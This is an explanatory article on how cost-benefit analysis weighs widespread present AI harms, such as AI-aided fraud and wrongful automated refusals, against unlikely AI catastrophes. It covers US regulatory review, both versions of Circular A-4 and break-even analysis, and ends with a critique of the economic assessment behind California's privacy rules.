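# Weighing widespread present AI harms against unlikely catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis

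## What cost-benefit analysis does, and the two kinds of AI harm it must compare

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by adding up the money value of their gains and losses for everyone affected. Governments have long used it on subjects such as air quality and car safety. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder subject because its harms differ so much in kind. Some already affect large numbers of people, while others may never happen but could kill billions if they did.

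Suppose a government agency has $50 million left in its budget, enough for only one of two proposals. The first would pay for a unit that blocks AI-aided fraud, such as phone calls that use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress. Millions of people are exposed to such fraud. The second would pay for safety tests on the most powerful AI systems, which might make a disaster slightly less likely. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, describes US agencies as making choices like this all the time, with scarce staff, money and political capital and a nearly unlimited list of possible priorities, but without formally using cost-benefit criteria to set the agenda.

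### Net benefit, ratios and expected value

An analyst who applied those criteria would first put a money value on what each proposal achieves. The *net benefit* is the total benefit minus the total cost, and the *benefit-cost ratio* is the total benefit divided by the total cost. If the fraud unit costs $50 million and prevents $89 million of losses, its net benefit is $39 million and its ratio is about 1.8.

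The benefit-cost ratio and the net benefit can rank projects differently. A $5 million pilot that prevents $30 million of losses has a higher ratio than the full unit, at 6, but a lower net benefit, at $25 million. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a US guidance note, tells agencies to emphasise net benefits. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* rejects simply ranking projects with different objectives by their ratios. Ratios also depend on bookkeeping. If an analyst enters the same sum as both a cost and a benefit, the ratio moves towards one but the net benefit doesn't change. Ratios are still useful when the budget is capped. If the agency could find ten separate pilots as good as the first, together they would easily beat the full unit.

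Valuing the safety tests takes a further step because nobody knows whether the disaster would happen without them. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected value of minus $10 million. If the tests lower the probability of the disaster from p to p − Δp, their expected benefit is Δp times the damage the disaster would do, whatever the value of p. Spending to prevent a disaster with a 5% chance is therefore a poor use of money if no available measure would lower that chance.

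### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis bases its prices on *willingness to pay*, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. For deaths, this gives the *value of a statistical life* (VSL).

If a safety measure cuts each of 10,000 people's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, it prevents one death on average, which economists call saving one statistical life. If each person would pay up to $1,000 for that cut, the group would pay $10 million, and that total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the same reasoning in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, with 100,000 people who would each pay $100. The agency stresses that the result is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

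Most of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more, and the extra pay per unit of risk implies a VSL. Other estimates come from surveys. EPA (2024), in *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. That figure is the mean of a curve fitted to 26 estimates, which range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The estimates date from 1974 to 1991, and the agency acknowledges that they may reflect outdated preferences. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $12.5 million for 2022 and $14.2 million for 2025.

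Cost-benefit analysis can place the same value on preventing scattered deaths and preventing a rare catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 people in one town each face a separate 1-in-10,000 risk of a fatal accident every year, so somebody dies in most years. In another town, a dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of bursting each year and killing all 10,000 residents at once, so centuries may pass without a death. Expected deaths are one a year in both towns, and an analyst using a standard VSL would pay $10 million to remove either danger for a year. People may not see the two dangers as equivalent. EPA lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among eight dimensions that affect how people perceive risk, but its science advisers found the evidence good enough only for adjustments to the VSL related to timing. It is also disputed whether a value derived from small individual risks still applies when everyone might die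 together.

### What the sum leaves out

A policy passes the test when total benefits exceed total costs. Some people will still lose by it, and the plain sum doesn't account for who they are. The justification, as EPA puts it, is that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, though the test doesn't require them to.

Who loses the money matters a good deal in AI-aided fraud. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, people aged 60 or over account for 14% of AI-related complaints but 39% of the lost dollars. That is about $112,000 per complaint, and many of these victims have few working years left to earn it back. An analyst can correct for poverty with a *distributional weight*, a factor that counts a dollar lost by a poorer person as more than a dollar lost by a richer one. Not every economist wants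 such weights in the standard method. Kenkel, commenting on a draft revision of the US guidance, objected that the analysis exists to judge market failures and economic efficiency, and that the draft's treatment of distribution departed from that purpose. The government finalised the revision in November 2023 and rescinded it in January 2025, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

Stolen money raises an odder problem. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK's manual for appraising public spending, defines an economic transfer as money that passes from one party to another with no good or service in return. Transfers cancel out, because the payer loses what the recipient gains. The Treasury's examples are things like taxes, grants and fines, but theft fits the wording too. On a literal reading, a fraud that moves $40,000 from a pensioner to a swindler costs society nothing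 apart from its side effects.

One solution is to limit whose gains count. The Green Book counts effects on UK residents. An American analysis that counted only effects on US residents would count an American victim's loss in full whenever the swindler lives abroad, and the FBI traces cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia. If the swindler lives in the US, the analyst has to exclude criminal gains explicitly.

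The residents-only rule has a much larger effect on global disasters. Less than 1% of the world's people live in the UK, so a British appraisal of a measure against a worldwide catastrophe would by default leave out more than 99 of every 100 deaths. The monetary total leaves out some effects, such as those on national security, which HM Treasury says analysts generally cannot express in money and should describe in numbers or words instead. The analysis also covers only options that somebody proposes. Livermore points out that US agencies analyse the rules they plan to issue, so they do not analyse a decision to do nothing about a catastrophic risk.

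### Diffuse present harms and tail catastrophes

A *diffuse present harm* is a loss that is already occurring, spread over many people and small or moderate for each. Examples include AI-aided fraud and wrongful refusals by automated systems that screen applications. A *tail catastrophe* is an outcome that analysts judge unlikely but whose damage would be vast, up to human extinction. The name refers to the thin outer end, or tail, of a probability distribution.

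Fraud fits the first definition imperfectly because individual losses can be large. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or nearly $40,000 per complaint. For AI-related investment scams, the average was about $145,000. People who lose $50 probably seldom file a complaint, so the average across all victims is probably lower. The harm is diffuse in that losses are spread across a country, but some victims are ruined.

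A harm's size, timing, certainty, reversibility and spread can vary separately, so the two kinds need not be opposites on every scale. Their definitions do not require one to be small, immediate, certain, reparable and widely shared, and the other to be the reverse.

A present harm can be enormous in total even though most households hardly notice it. The US Federal Trade Commission's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress, puts reported losses from all fraud, with or without AI, at $15.9 billion in 2025. The commission estimates that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, allowing for the many victims who never report. That upper figure equals about 14,300 statistical lives at the Department of Transportation's VSL of $13.7 million for that year.

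A tail risk can also be close in time. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. No such event has happened, so the estimates rest on near-misses, models and trends instead of past frequencies, and the AI figure is the most speculative. Together they come to about 17% over a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade, which gives each American roughly a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. A 1% risk within a decade is low, but it is neither remote nor tiny. Before any catastrophe happens, the risk is also widespread, because everyone carries a small share of it, just as everyone carries a small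 risk of being defrauded.

Present harms can be uncertain too. AI-aided fraud clearly exists, but the size of the losses is hard to establish. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts them at $6.3 billion for 2025, seven times the FBI's count. The federation's *The Scam Economy* explains that it multiplies reported losses from all online crime by 7.1 to allow for underreporting, and the AI figure matches that multiplier. This assumes that victims of AI-aided fraud underreport at the same rate as victims of other online crime. It also doesn't account for people who reported a scam without realising that AI was involved, and the FBI says there are many of them. The $6.3 billion is a fair upper figure for a calculation, but actual losses could be higher.

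Both kinds of harm vary in how reversible they are. Some stolen money is returned, and the FTC obtained more than $1.8 billion in redress for consumers in fiscal 2025, but a pensioner may not recover lost savings. Among catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley reserve the term "existential" for those that destroy humanity's long-term potential, which excludes a disaster from which people recover, even if the recovery takes millennia.

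The hardest case to classify is a long run of small harms that ends in disaster. Climate change, which Livermore uses as an example of a catastrophic risk made worse by inaction, works this way, since one car journey does negligible damage but all of them together change the climate. AI could conceivably follow the same pattern. Faked voices and documents might each do somebody a little harm and, over the years, erode the trust on which banks, courts and elections rely, until one of these fails in a crisis. The definitions can handle this case if analysts apply them to losses rather than causes. The losses along the way are diffuse present harm, the possible collapse is a tail catastrophe, and a measure that stops the fakes counts as reducing both. An analyst can miss the second benefit by choosing too short an appraisal period. The Green Book's standard period for a regulation is ten years,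 which would exclude a collapse in year fifteen.

### Testing for a dominated ranking

When comparing the fraud unit with the safety tests, it helps to know which figures determine the result. A *dominated ranking* is one that depends only on the figures for one kind of harm, whatever plausible figures the analyst enters for the other.

To test whether one set of figures dominates, the analyst fixes the catastrophe figures at one plausible setting, varies the fraud figures from their lowest plausible value to their highest, and checks whether the order of the two measures changes. The analyst repeats this at the other plausible settings for the catastrophe. If varying the fraud figures never changes the order, the catastrophe figures dominate. The analyst then repeats the test with the roles swapped. This extends two routine exercises that have their own chapters in HM Treasury's *Green Book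 supplementary guidance*: sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs, and switching values, the points at which an input reverses the choice. Break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unknown benefit must be for a measure to cover its cost, is closely related.

Both measures cost $50 million, so the one with the larger benefit is the better choice. Suppose the fraud unit prevents a tenth of one year's AI-aided fraud, which is worth $89 million by the FBI's count and $630 million by the Consumer Federation's. Assume the disaster would cause $100 trillion in damage, a round number chosen only for the arithmetic.

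| Δp from the safety tests | Expected benefit of the tests | Winner if AI-aided fraud costs $893 million a year | Winner if it costs $6.3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | Fraud unit | Fraud unit |
| 1 in 500,000 | $200 million | Safety tests | Fraud unit |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | Safety tests | Safety tests |

If the only plausible values of Δp were 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, say because two camps of experts each held firmly to one of them, the catastrophe figures would dominate. The choice would depend entirely on which camp the agency believed, and the sevenfold uncertainty about fraud would make no difference. The catastrophe figures would dominate in this sense even though the fraud unit would still be the better choice under the lower estimate. If Δp were instead between about 1 in 1.1 million and 1 in 160,000, better fraud statistics could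 change the decision. The catastrophe figures therefore do not strictly dominate over the whole range of Δp, though the fraud figures matter only within a sevenfold window of that thousandfold range.

A larger value alone does not mean that a ranking is dominated. If the best estimates were $1 billion for the tests and $300 million for the fraud unit, the tests would come first, but a plausible fraud figure of $2 billion would reverse the order, so the ranking would not be dominated. If the two ranges do not overlap, the ranking of that pair counts as dominated. This is not a problem when the figures are well founded, because the comparison is meant to find a clear winner. It becomes a problem when one side's figures determine the ranking of every pair of measures an agency considers, because then nothing anyone could learn about the other harm would change a decision.

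## How regulators treat catastrophic and unquantified risks

Taxpayers would pay for both the fraud unit and the safety tests. A government can also shift most of the cost to companies through regulation, such as by requiring phone networks to screen calls for cloned voices or requiring AI developers to run the safety tests themselves. In the United States, federal rules of this kind go through a review built around cost-benefit analysis, and the details of that review affect how much weight a harm can get when it has no dollar value attached.

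### The steps of US regulatory review

Congress first gives an agency authority over a subject. The agency drafts a rule and analyses its effects under Circular A-4, a manual from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It then sends the draft to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), whose staff check the analysis, collect objections from other departments and can return the rule for more work. The agency next publishes the proposal, takes public comments, makes changes and sends the final version to OIRA for a second review. Once the rule is final, opponents can sue and Congress can vote to cancel it.

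The system is based on Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, which allows agencies to issue a rule only after a reasoned finding that its benefits justify its costs, unless a statute forbids the comparison. "Economically significant" rules require the fullest analysis. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as rules that have a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or that materially harm areas such as jobs, the environment or public health.

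Independent agencies such as the FTC were long exempt from this review. President Trump extended it to them by executive order in February 2025. Graham and Noe describe the change in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026) and point out that it had long had support from both parties. Both worked at OIRA from 2001 to 2006, Graham as its head. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out the agencies' new duties. An FTC rule against AI-aided fraud would therefore now go to OIRA, as would another agency's rule on AI safety tests.

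Courts also expect agencies to weigh costs against benefits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good, and Graham and Noe expect courts to apply this requirement more strictly in future. They cite a 2026 case in which a federal court in Texas threw out an FTC rule on the notice companies must give before a merger, partly because the commission had not adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. Agencies therefore have a legal motive to put some number on a rule's main benefit, even when it is hard to price.

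### What the two versions of Circular A-4 ask for

OMB issued Circular A-4 in September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. Under the 2003 version, an agency can describe the main uncertainties and vary the doubtful inputs for a smaller rule, but it must do a formal analysis with probability distributions for a rule with yearly effects above $1 billion. If scientists disagree too much for anyone to defend a distribution, analysts present results under several plausible scenarios and give the evidence for each. Most estimates of an AI catastrophe would fall under that last provision because they involve *deep uncertainty*, in which no single probability distribution is agreed on or well supported. Scenarios without probabilities don't produce an expected value, so the agency has to choose between measures by judgement.

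When probabilities are available, the default in the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US guidance on regulatory analysis, is to treat society as risk-neutral, so a possible loss counts for exactly its expected value. This may undervalue protection against very large losses, since most people who insure their houses pay more than their expected loss. Analysts may depart from the default if they explain why. The 2023 version gave them more room to do so, by valuing a gamble at the certain sum that people would regard as equally good or bad. Neither version gives a monetary value for human extinction or the collapse of a civilisation, so an agency would have to work one out itself.

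For a worldwide catastrophe, the larger difference between the two versions is geographic scope. Under the 2003 text, the main analysis covers effects on US citizens and residents, and agencies report any effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision kept the draft's recommendations to take a global point of view, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a disaster killed the same share of people everywhere, a global analysis would count roughly 24 times as many deaths as a domestic one.

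Diffuse present harms gain more weight from the 2023 approach to distribution. The 2003 version has agencies describe who gains and who loses separately from the total, so that officials can consider both. The 2023 version let agencies adjust the total itself with distributional weights. It set relative risk aversion (η), which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer, at 1.4. A person's weight is the median income divided by that person's income, raised to the power η. Someone on half the median income gets a weight of 2 to the power 1.4, or about 2.6, so a $40,000 theft from that person counts as about $106,000. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* lists the new guidance on distribution among the main changes, along with a lower discount rate.

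Both versions, like the Green Book, let analysts use numbers or words to report effects that have no price. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that the 2023 revision also changed the guidance on non-monetised effects, but break-even analysis remained a recommended tool.

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 lasted little more than a year. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14192, is dated 31 January and directs OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15, which it dates to 12 February, so accounts of the 2023 version's end give either January or February 2025. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 contains no later change to the circular.

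A separate manual, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes and would fit the fraud unit better. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the circular's 1992 version on 8 April. Graham and Noe think some Biden-era changes to regulatory review are likely to return, perhaps in modified form.

### A budget that counts only costs

Executive Order 14192 also created a second system of accounting for regulatory costs. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten to repeal, and savings from repeals must offset the costs of new rules. Starting in fiscal year 2026, OMB caps the total regulatory cost each agency may add, and the cap can be negative.

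These accounts exclude benefits. Writing as OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025) tells agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* to record as savings only the kinds of effect they have traditionally recorded as costs. Suppose a safety rule reduces medical bills by preventing injuries. If the agency has always treated the lower bills as a benefit, it must not subtract the higher bills from its savings when it repeals the rule. Costs without a dollar value can still count, weighted by how significant and certain they are.

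OIRA also has to compare costs that last for different lengths of time. Its *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives the example of a new regulation that costs $200 million a year indefinitely and a reporting requirement that an agency delays for one year, saving $200 million once. At the 7% discount rate used for these accounts, the regulation's cost has a present value of $200 million ÷ 0.07, or about $2.9 billion. The saving from the delay is worth $200 million × 0.07, or $14 million a year, so it offsets only 7% of the regulation's cost.

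This is a sound way to compare one cost with another, but it cannot show whether a rule is worth having. Suppose the requirement to screen for cloned voices costs phone networks $200 million a year and prevents $630 million of fraud, for a net benefit of $430 million. To balance the budget, the agency repeals an older rule that also costs $200 million a year but brings $800 million in benefits. The accounts show a net cost of zero, but the public loses $600 million a year from the repeal and gains only $430 million from the new rule, leaving it $170 million a year worse off.

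Executive Order 12866, which still applies, is supposed to prevent such a trade. Clark's guidance repeats that agencies must weigh benefits as well as costs when they repeal a rule. An agency that did this honestly would reject the repeal in the example. If it then found no other acceptable savings, it would have to shelve the new rule, and the public would lose $430 million a year instead. Critics doubt that agencies are weighing both sides. In *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026), Farber accuses them of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back, and in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026), Farber disputes the savings that EPA attributes to its repeals.

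The best argument for a cost budget is that agencies rarely revisit old rules unless somebody makes them. Livermore reports that when the Obama administration ordered a review of existing rules, agencies found several hundred possible reforms that promised billions of dollars in net savings. But that order didn't set a quota, and agencies could keep any rule that was still worth its cost. Livermore objects that nothing in the first Trump administration's version of the budget, which required two repeals for each new rule, made agencies maximise net benefits.

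A cost budget leaves out both kinds of AI harm. If the screening rule and a rule requiring safety tests impose equal costs on companies, their entries are identical. Those entries stay the same whether AI-aided fraud costs $893 million or $6.3 billion a year, and whether the tests lower the probability of disaster by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000. The budget avoids a dominated ranking only because neither harm's figures can affect the order.

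The exemptions are less even-handed. Rules that serve national or homeland security can be exempt, and these could include a requirement to test whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons. The agency's cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's main direct benefit. OIRA must also agree either that there is good cause to skip the usual public notice or, for other types of rule, that applying the budget would be impracticable or against the public interest. A rule against consumer fraud would be unlikely to meet the first condition. It might qualify as an emergency measure, but that exemption usually only gives the agency more time to find the offsets.

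### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis is useful when an agency can estimate a rule's cost but not its benefit. A measure that costs C and is aimed at a catastrophe with damage D breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by C ÷ D. The safety tests cost $50 million and the assumed damage is $100 trillion, so they must lower the probability by at least 1 in 2 million to break even. The fraud unit costs the same, so to break even it must prevent 5.6% of one year's AI-aided fraud using the FBI's figures, or 0.8% using the Consumer Federation's.

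Counterterrorism rules often call for this method, because nobody can say how many attacks a rule will stop. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), Willis and LaTourrette of the research organisation RAND applied it to a planned Department of Homeland Security rule. The rule would require travellers entering the United States by land, including Americans returning from Canada or Mexico, to show a passport or a similar secure document.

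The researchers used a commercial model that insurers use to estimate losses from terrorism, which gave an expected loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value placed on deaths and injuries. They divided the rule's yearly cost by that loss and found that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of terrorism by 7% to 13%. These figures imply a cost of roughly $350 million a year. If the true risk was half the model's estimate, the rule would need to reduce it by 14% to 26%. If the true risk was double the estimate, a reduction of about 3.5% to 6.6% would be enough.

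The result narrowed the question for officials from what security was worth in general to whether document checks at land borders could prevent about one-tenth of the expected losses. That is still hard to judge, because some attackers hold valid passports, others already live in the country, and people who fear the checks may choose another way in. The calculation cannot establish how many attacks the checks would stop, but it implies that someone who expects them to stop one in a hundred should reject the rule, and someone who expects them to stop one in four should accept it unless the risk is much lower than the model's estimate.

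Break-even analysis gives a clear answer when the threshold falls outside the range anyone finds plausible. If the passport rule had needed to reduce terrorism by 150%, it would have failed by anyone's estimate, since no rule can prevent more attacks than would otherwise occur. The analysis is also useful when someone can collect evidence on whether the threshold is achievable. For example, a pilot of the fraud unit in a few cities could show whether preventing 5.6% of losses is realistic.

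For a catastrophe that has never happened, the method can make a guess look like a calculation. The threshold of 1 in 2 million is only as reliable as the assumed damage of $100 trillion. If the damage were $1 trillion, the threshold would be 1 in 20,000, and if it were $10,000 trillion, it would be 1 in 200 million. A very small threshold also seems easy to meet, so an official might approve the tests on the grounds that they must surely lower the risk by 1 in 2 million. The same reasoning would approve any $50 million project presented as a safety measure, including one that did nothing or made matters worse.

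One remedy is to express the threshold as a share of the existing risk, as the passport study did. If the probability of disaster is 1 in 100, a reduction of 1 in 2 million removes only 0.005% of the risk. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the tests have to remove 5%, which is a much stronger claim about how well they work. The credibility of a given Δp therefore often depends on p, even though its expected benefit does not. An agency that publishes a break-even figure should give it both as an absolute reduction and as a share of the existing risk, and explain why it thinks the measure can reach the threshold.

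### When no agency proposes anything

Livermore argues that the main obstacle to using cost-benefit analysis on catastrophic risks is that no one reviews agencies' inaction, and that this is a more serious problem than any fault in the method. Agencies choose their priorities under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House and interest groups. OIRA sees only the resulting draft rules and suggests changes to them.

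This would matter less if agencies always wanted to regulate too much, because they would then propose measures against every risk within their reach, and OIRA would only need to remove the bad ones. Some economists have expected agencies to do this because their leaders want bigger budgets and more power. Livermore replies that the leaders' pay does not rise with their budgets, that expansion brings controversy, and that a new rule takes years of work, which a court can undo. Some appointees want to shrink the agency they run.

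Livermore gives legal, political and psychological reasons why regulators may be especially likely to neglect catastrophic risks. In 2022 no agency led on advanced AI the way EPA leads on pollution. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm do not vote in US elections, because they are foreigners or not yet born. People also tend to ignore probabilities below some threshold, even when the risk builds up over time. A yearly chance of one in a million becomes about 5% over 50,000 years. Livermore acknowledges that psychology can also have the opposite effect, because people overestimate dangers that are vivid or especially dreaded, and films have made some catastrophes very vivid.

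The law also biases agencies toward inaction. An agency must collect evidence, answer comments and defend its reasoning in court when it issues a rule, but it has few such duties when it does nothing. Courts can in theory order an agency to act, but Livermore describes that power as nearly a dead letter. The stricter judicial scrutiny that Graham and Noe welcome could strengthen this bias by making rules harder to issue without making inaction any harder.

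Livermore believes that agencies with long experience and strong mandates, such as those for car safety and air quality, can mostly be relied on to notice problems. AI-aided fraud is closer to that situation than an AI catastrophe is, since the FBI and the FTC already deal with fraud. But responsibility for wrongful automated refusals is divided among the federal and state bodies that oversee lending, housing, employment and insurance, so diffuse present harms can also lack a clearly responsible agency.

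The proposed remedy is a *Catastrophic Risk Review*. The president would start it by executive order, and OIRA would run it with a group drawn from other agencies. They would list catastrophic risks, invite public comments and compare the costs and benefits of possible responses, including research funding, new laws and regulations. After working through the backlog, the group would update its findings periodically. Livermore wants the review to look for high net benefits and to avoid a precautionary standard, which opponents could dismiss as outside OIRA's role.

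OIRA has done something similar on a smaller scale. Under Graham, it sent agencies about a dozen "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular actions. Perhaps the most successful, according to Livermore, asked the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with trans fat labels on food. The Obama-era review involved the whole government but covered only existing rules.

Livermore concedes that OIRA is badly overstretched, and says Congress should give the office more money if it takes on this work. It is also unclear whether the earlier efforts were a good use of agencies' time, because they may have delayed projects with higher net benefits. Livermore thinks many available measures would pass a cost-benefit test under existing methods, but does not work through the figures for any of them. A review confined to catastrophes could also tilt the agenda the other way, because officials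 would search systematically for worthwhile measures against tail risks, while there might still be nobody to propose a better measure against a diffuse harm.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic risks. In 2024, RAND published an assessment for the two agencies that included AI. The assessment examined the risks but did not rank possible measures against them by net benefit.

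In the UK and the EU, review also begins with a proposal. British departments appraise regulations using the Treasury's Green Book, and an independent Regulatory Policy Committee checks their work. The European Commission follows its *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board can issue a negative opinion on a weak impact assessment. The Commission also offsets new administrative burdens under a "one in, one out" policy, which is much milder than a ten-to-one ratio. The UK's National Risk Register is closer to Livermore's starting point. It lists serious hazards whether or not anyone has proposed a response and rates the likelihood and impact of each, but it does not include the costs and benefits of reducing them.

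## Putting a price on widespread present harms from AI

A recent case in California shows how hard it is to price the benefits of regulating AI systems already in use. The California Privacy Protection Agency drafted rules with three main parts. Businesses that handle a lot of personal information would have to audit their cybersecurity every year. They would also have to assess privacy risks before using that information in certain ways. If they used software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, they would have to tell those people, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out.

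### What California priced

State law requires a detailed economic assessment of any rule with an impact above $50 million. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the draft rules would cost California businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* attributes about $2 billion of this to cybersecurity audits, $835 million to the rules on automated decisions and $207 million to risk assessments. The rest was for changes to existing privacy rules. Over ten years, the estimated cost averaged about $1 billion a year.

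The estimated benefits were much larger, rising from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036. The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviewed the assessment, gives the average as $18.6 billion a year.

All of the priced benefit came from avoided cybercrime. Behnke and colleagues started with the losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven crimes, including ransomware, data breaches and business email compromise, in which criminals take over a company's email account to redirect payments. They extended the trend from 2016 to 2023, which gave losses of $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036. They multiplied these losses by five because they assumed that victims report only 20% of them. They also assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total, which gives a benefit of $66.3 billion in 2036 ($105.2 billion × 5 × 0.126).

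This calculation does not depend on how many automated decisions are wrong or unfair. Behnke and colleagues found no data for pricing the benefits of the automated-decision rules, so they described those benefits in words. They expected less discrimination and more control for consumers over their personal information. They also left out the fear and stress that follow identity theft. They thought the vast majority of the benefits could not be quantified.

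### The disputed growth rate

Genest and Williams (2024) argued in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, that the assessment contained an arithmetical error. The Chamber had an interest in the answer, but the arithmetic is easy to check, and Genest and Williams are right.

The growth rates in the memo imply that reported losses from business email compromise rose 358%, or about 4.6-fold, between 2016 and 2023. Behnke and colleagues divided 358% by eight years to get 44.8% a year, then used that figure as a compound rate. Compounding at 44.8% over the seven years from 2016 to 2023 would have given a thirteenfold rise. The compound rate that matches the 4.6-fold rise is 24.3%.

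The gap widens with every year of the projection. Using compound rates for all seven crimes, Genest and Williams put reported losses in 2036 at $9.2 billion instead of $105.2 billion. If the other assumptions stay the same, the benefit in that year falls from $66.3 billion to about $5.8 billion.

A plausibility check would have raised the same doubt. With the fivefold adjustment for underreporting, the original projection implies that these seven crimes would cost California about $526 billion in 2036. Genest and Williams, who put the figure at $523 billion, point out that this roughly equals the current output of the state's business and professional services sector. Companies would spend heavily on security long before losses reached that level, even without an audit requirement.

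The other two assumptions are also weak. The 20% reporting rate comes from an FBI finding about victims of a single ransomware group, Hive. Ransomware made up only about 1% of the 2023 losses in the calculation, and the share of victims who report may differ from the share of dollar losses reported. The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey of data breaches. Breaches at organisations with a high level of noncompliance cost $5.05 million on average, $560,000 more than the overall average. These organisations probably differ from others in many ways, so the gap is poor evidence of what new audits would achieve. Even if a noncompliant organisation brought its costs down to the average, the reduction would be 11%, not 12.6%.

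The rules could still pass a cost-benefit test. The agency estimated their ongoing costs at no more than about $930 million a year. With the corrected losses for 2036 and the fivefold adjustment, the rules would break even in that year by preventing 2% of cybercrime losses. If the reported losses were the only losses, the rules would have to prevent 10% of them.

Genest and Williams also think the cost estimates are too low. Some of their reasons are sound. For example, the assessment counted wages but left out employers' payments for health insurance and pensions. Others are as speculative as the projection they criticise. They take a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise global output by 7%, convert it to $400 billion a year for California by 2036, and warn that stifling even a small fraction of automation would cost tens of billions. They don't estimate the fraction. At 1% the loss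 would be $4 billion a year, and at 0.01% it would be $40 million.

The Department of Finance generally agreed with the method and did not mention the growth-rate error. It did ask for an explanation of some results, including a projected rise of nearly 36% in statewide investment by 2036.

### Weaker rules with larger benefits

Business groups, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed the agency to scale back its rules, and in 2025 its board narrowed them. The part on automated decisions now applies only when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision. The agency estimates that this covers 5,233 firms, or 10% of the businesses subject to the privacy law. LAist, a news outlet, reported that the first-year cost of this part fell from $834 million to $143 million. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, called the automated-decision rules "cut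 to the bone", according to the National Law Review. The privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that the new definition left out many harmful uses, and wanted it to include software that assists a human decision-maker.

The final figures appear in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which officials signed in August and September 2025. Estimated costs over ten years are $4.8 billion, down from $9.7 billion in the agency's earlier estimate. Estimated benefits are $282 billion, up from $186 billion, an increase of about 50%, even though the final rules are weaker and take effect more slowly.

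The agency attributes the increase to cumulative reductions in cybercrime once the rules are fully in force, but most of it appears to come from a change in the years counted. The 2024 assessment covered 2027 to 2036, while the final figures cover 2028 to 2037. This removes 2027, worth $1.5 billion, and adds 2037, worth $111 billion, or 39% of the ten-year total. The 2037 figure is 67% above the old figure for 2036, close to the 66% annual growth that the 2024 assessment used for data breaches, so the final version seems to keep the disputed growth rates.

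The same form compares the rules with two alternatives, but the comparison is hard to believe. The less strict alternative costs $7.8 billion, more than the rules do. The stricter one has benefits of $186 billion, which is less than the rules' benefits and the same as the total from 2024. The agency most likely updated the figures for its chosen rules but not for the alternatives.

When the agency narrowed the automated-decision rules to exempt nine-tenths of businesses, the recorded costs fell but the recorded benefits did not, because nobody had put a price on the benefits. By the same accounting, abolishing the rules altogether would be a further improvement, saving $448 million over ten years, or about $8,600 a year for each firm still covered. If a wrongful refusal costs its victim $5,000 (a figure assumed for illustration), the rules would pay for themselves by preventing about two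 refusals per firm each year.

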